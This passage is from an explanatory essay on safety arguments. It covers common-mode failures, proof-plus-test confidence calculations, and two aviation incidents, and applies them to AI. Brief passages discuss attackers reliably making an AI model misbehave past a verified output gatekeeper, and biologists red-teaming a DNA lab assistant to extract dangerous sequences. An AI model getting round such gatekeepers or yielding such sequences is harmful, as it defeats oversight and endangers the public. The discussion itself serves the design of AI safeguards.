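In practice nobody knows the exact values of p₁ and p₂, and what people learn about one part can change their opinion of the other. If the complex part fails a test because its developers misunderstood the requirement, the developers of the simple part may have misunderstood it too. Littlewood and Rushby handle this by adding C, the probability of a mistake common to both parts, and assuming that such a mistake always makes the system fail:

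P(both fail) ≤ C + (1 − C) × p₁ × p₂

Here p₁ and p₂ are people's best estimates, leaving common mistakes aside. If C is 1 in 100,000, p₁ is 1 in 1,000 and p₂ is 1 in 100, the total is about 2 in 100,000. Improving p₁ and p₂ to 1 in 10,000 each reduces their product to 1 in 100 million, but the total is still just over 1 in 100,000. Almost all of the remaining risk then comes from common mistakes, which further proof or testing of the separate parts would not reduce.

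A 2005 aircraft incident shows what such a mistake looks like. Two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped because their fuel tanks were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Two computers managed the fuel, and the one that the system rated healthier could not send commands to the pumps. A separate monitor could warn of low fuel, but the aircraft blocked its warnings unless both fuel computers had failed. The mistaken criterion for a healthy computer had therefore disabled both the pumping and the warning.

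In 1997, a monitor on American Airlines Flight 903 treated any roll rate above 40 degrees per second as faulty data. The aircraft had stalled and was in fact rolling that fast. The monitor triggered a reset that blanked the main instruments while the pilots were struggling to regain control. Littlewood and Rushby stress that the monitor worked exactly as its designers had specified. They do not mention a formal proof, but a valid one would only have confirmed that the monitor met its specification.

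An AI model behind a verified gatekeeper, which checks the model's outputs before they take effect, has a similar structure to the reactor's protection system. But p₁ refers to randomly chosen situations, and an attacker does not choose at random. If someone can reliably make the model misbehave, p₁ is close to 1 and the bound is little better than p₂ alone, so nearly all of the protection comes from the gatekeeper and its specification.

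### One program with a proof and a test

Often the proof and the tests are about the same program. A British defence standard suggested combining the two in a single safety argument. Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, calculated how much this helps. Their examples use the claim that a program fails less than once in 1,000 uses, and *doubt* is the probability that this claim is false even though the proof and all the tests succeeded.

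Testers need a way to decide whether each result is right, called an *oracle*. A wrong oracle can make tests misleading, just as a wrong specification can make a proof misleading. Littlewood and Wright pessimistically assume that a proof always succeeds when the specification is wrong and that a program always passes its tests when the oracle is wrong.

In one example, the specification has a 20% chance of being wrong and the program passes 4,602 tests. If the test oracle is always right when the specification is wrong, the remaining doubt about the program's reliability is 0.022%, because the tests would almost certainly have exposed a program that fails too often. If the oracle is always wrong when the specification is wrong, the doubt is 9.8%, more than 400 times as much. The formula gives the same 9.8% for the proof alone, so tests that share the specification's error do not reduce the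 doubt.

In the paper's most encouraging example, success in either the proof or the tests alone leaves a doubt of about 12%, and success in both reduces it to 4.5%. That is three times the 1.4% obtained by multiplying the two doubts, but it is still lower than Littlewood and Wright's description implies. They describe errors in the specification and the oracle as positively associated, but their printed probabilities make the two errors *less* likely to occur together than if they were independent. The table uses their formula and changes only this association.

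| Chance that specification and oracle are both wrong | Proof alone | Tests alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (as published) | 12.0% | 12.4% | 4.5% |
| 17.5% (independent errors) | 12.0% | 12.6% | 6.9% |
| 25% (positively associated errors) | 12.0% | 12.9% | 9.1% |

If the association is positive, which is more realistic when the same people write the specification and the tests, combining them removes only about a quarter of the doubt instead of nearly two thirds.

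A successful proof can make people less confident in a program that has already passed its tests. In another example, someone starts out 80.0% confident in the program. A successful proof alone would raise this to 96.6%, and 10,006 passed tests alone would raise it to 99.96%, but both together raise it to only 96.7%.

The reason is that this person thinks the specification is almost certainly right but the program is very unlikely to be perfect. The proof should succeed less than 1% of the time if the specification is right, but it always succeeds if the specification is wrong, so a successful proof multiplies the odds of a wrong specification by about 118. After the proof and the tests, the person's estimate of the probability that the specification is wrong has risen from 0.03% to 3.7%. A wrong specification also makes a wrong oracle more likely, so the passed tests become less convincing.

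Tests alone can have the same effect. In one case, 17,921 passed tests reduce confidence from 99.6% to 66.8%, because a broken oracle explains the results better than an almost flawless program does.

Littlewood and Wright found these examples by searching for suitable numbers, and they acknowledge that some of the beliefs may be unrealistic. They could not find an example in which passed tests lowered confidence after a proof had raised it. Still, the reasoning applies outside the model, where a proof that succeeds much more easily than anyone expected is a reason to recheck the specification.

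### When one misunderstanding defeats both

The invented program from earlier had a risk of about 2% after its proof, almost all of it from specification errors. Suppose the company also runs tests that detect 70% of serious faults when the testers have understood the requirement. Let s be the proportion of specification errors that the testers share, and assume that the tests miss every fault that results from a shared error. If the program passes, the remaining risk is approximately:

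2% × (0.3 + 0.7s)

The risk falls to 0.6% when the testers share none of the errors, falls to 1.3% when they share half, and stays at 2% when they share all of them. Writing about catastrophic risks, Ord and colleagues likewise argue that a second argument for a conclusion is valuable to the extent that its flaws are independent of those in the first.

Using two methods does not by itself make their errors independent. An AI agent that writes both the specification and the tests can make the same mistake in each. Even separate authors share any mistake in the document they work from. If the SSH standard had been wrong, two careful teams could have followed it and agreed on the wrong answer.

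If evaluators of the DNA laboratory's assistant asked only for sequences on the official list, their test would have the same gap as its specification. They could test the specification as well as the program by asking biologists to get anything dangerous out of the assistant, without showing them the list.
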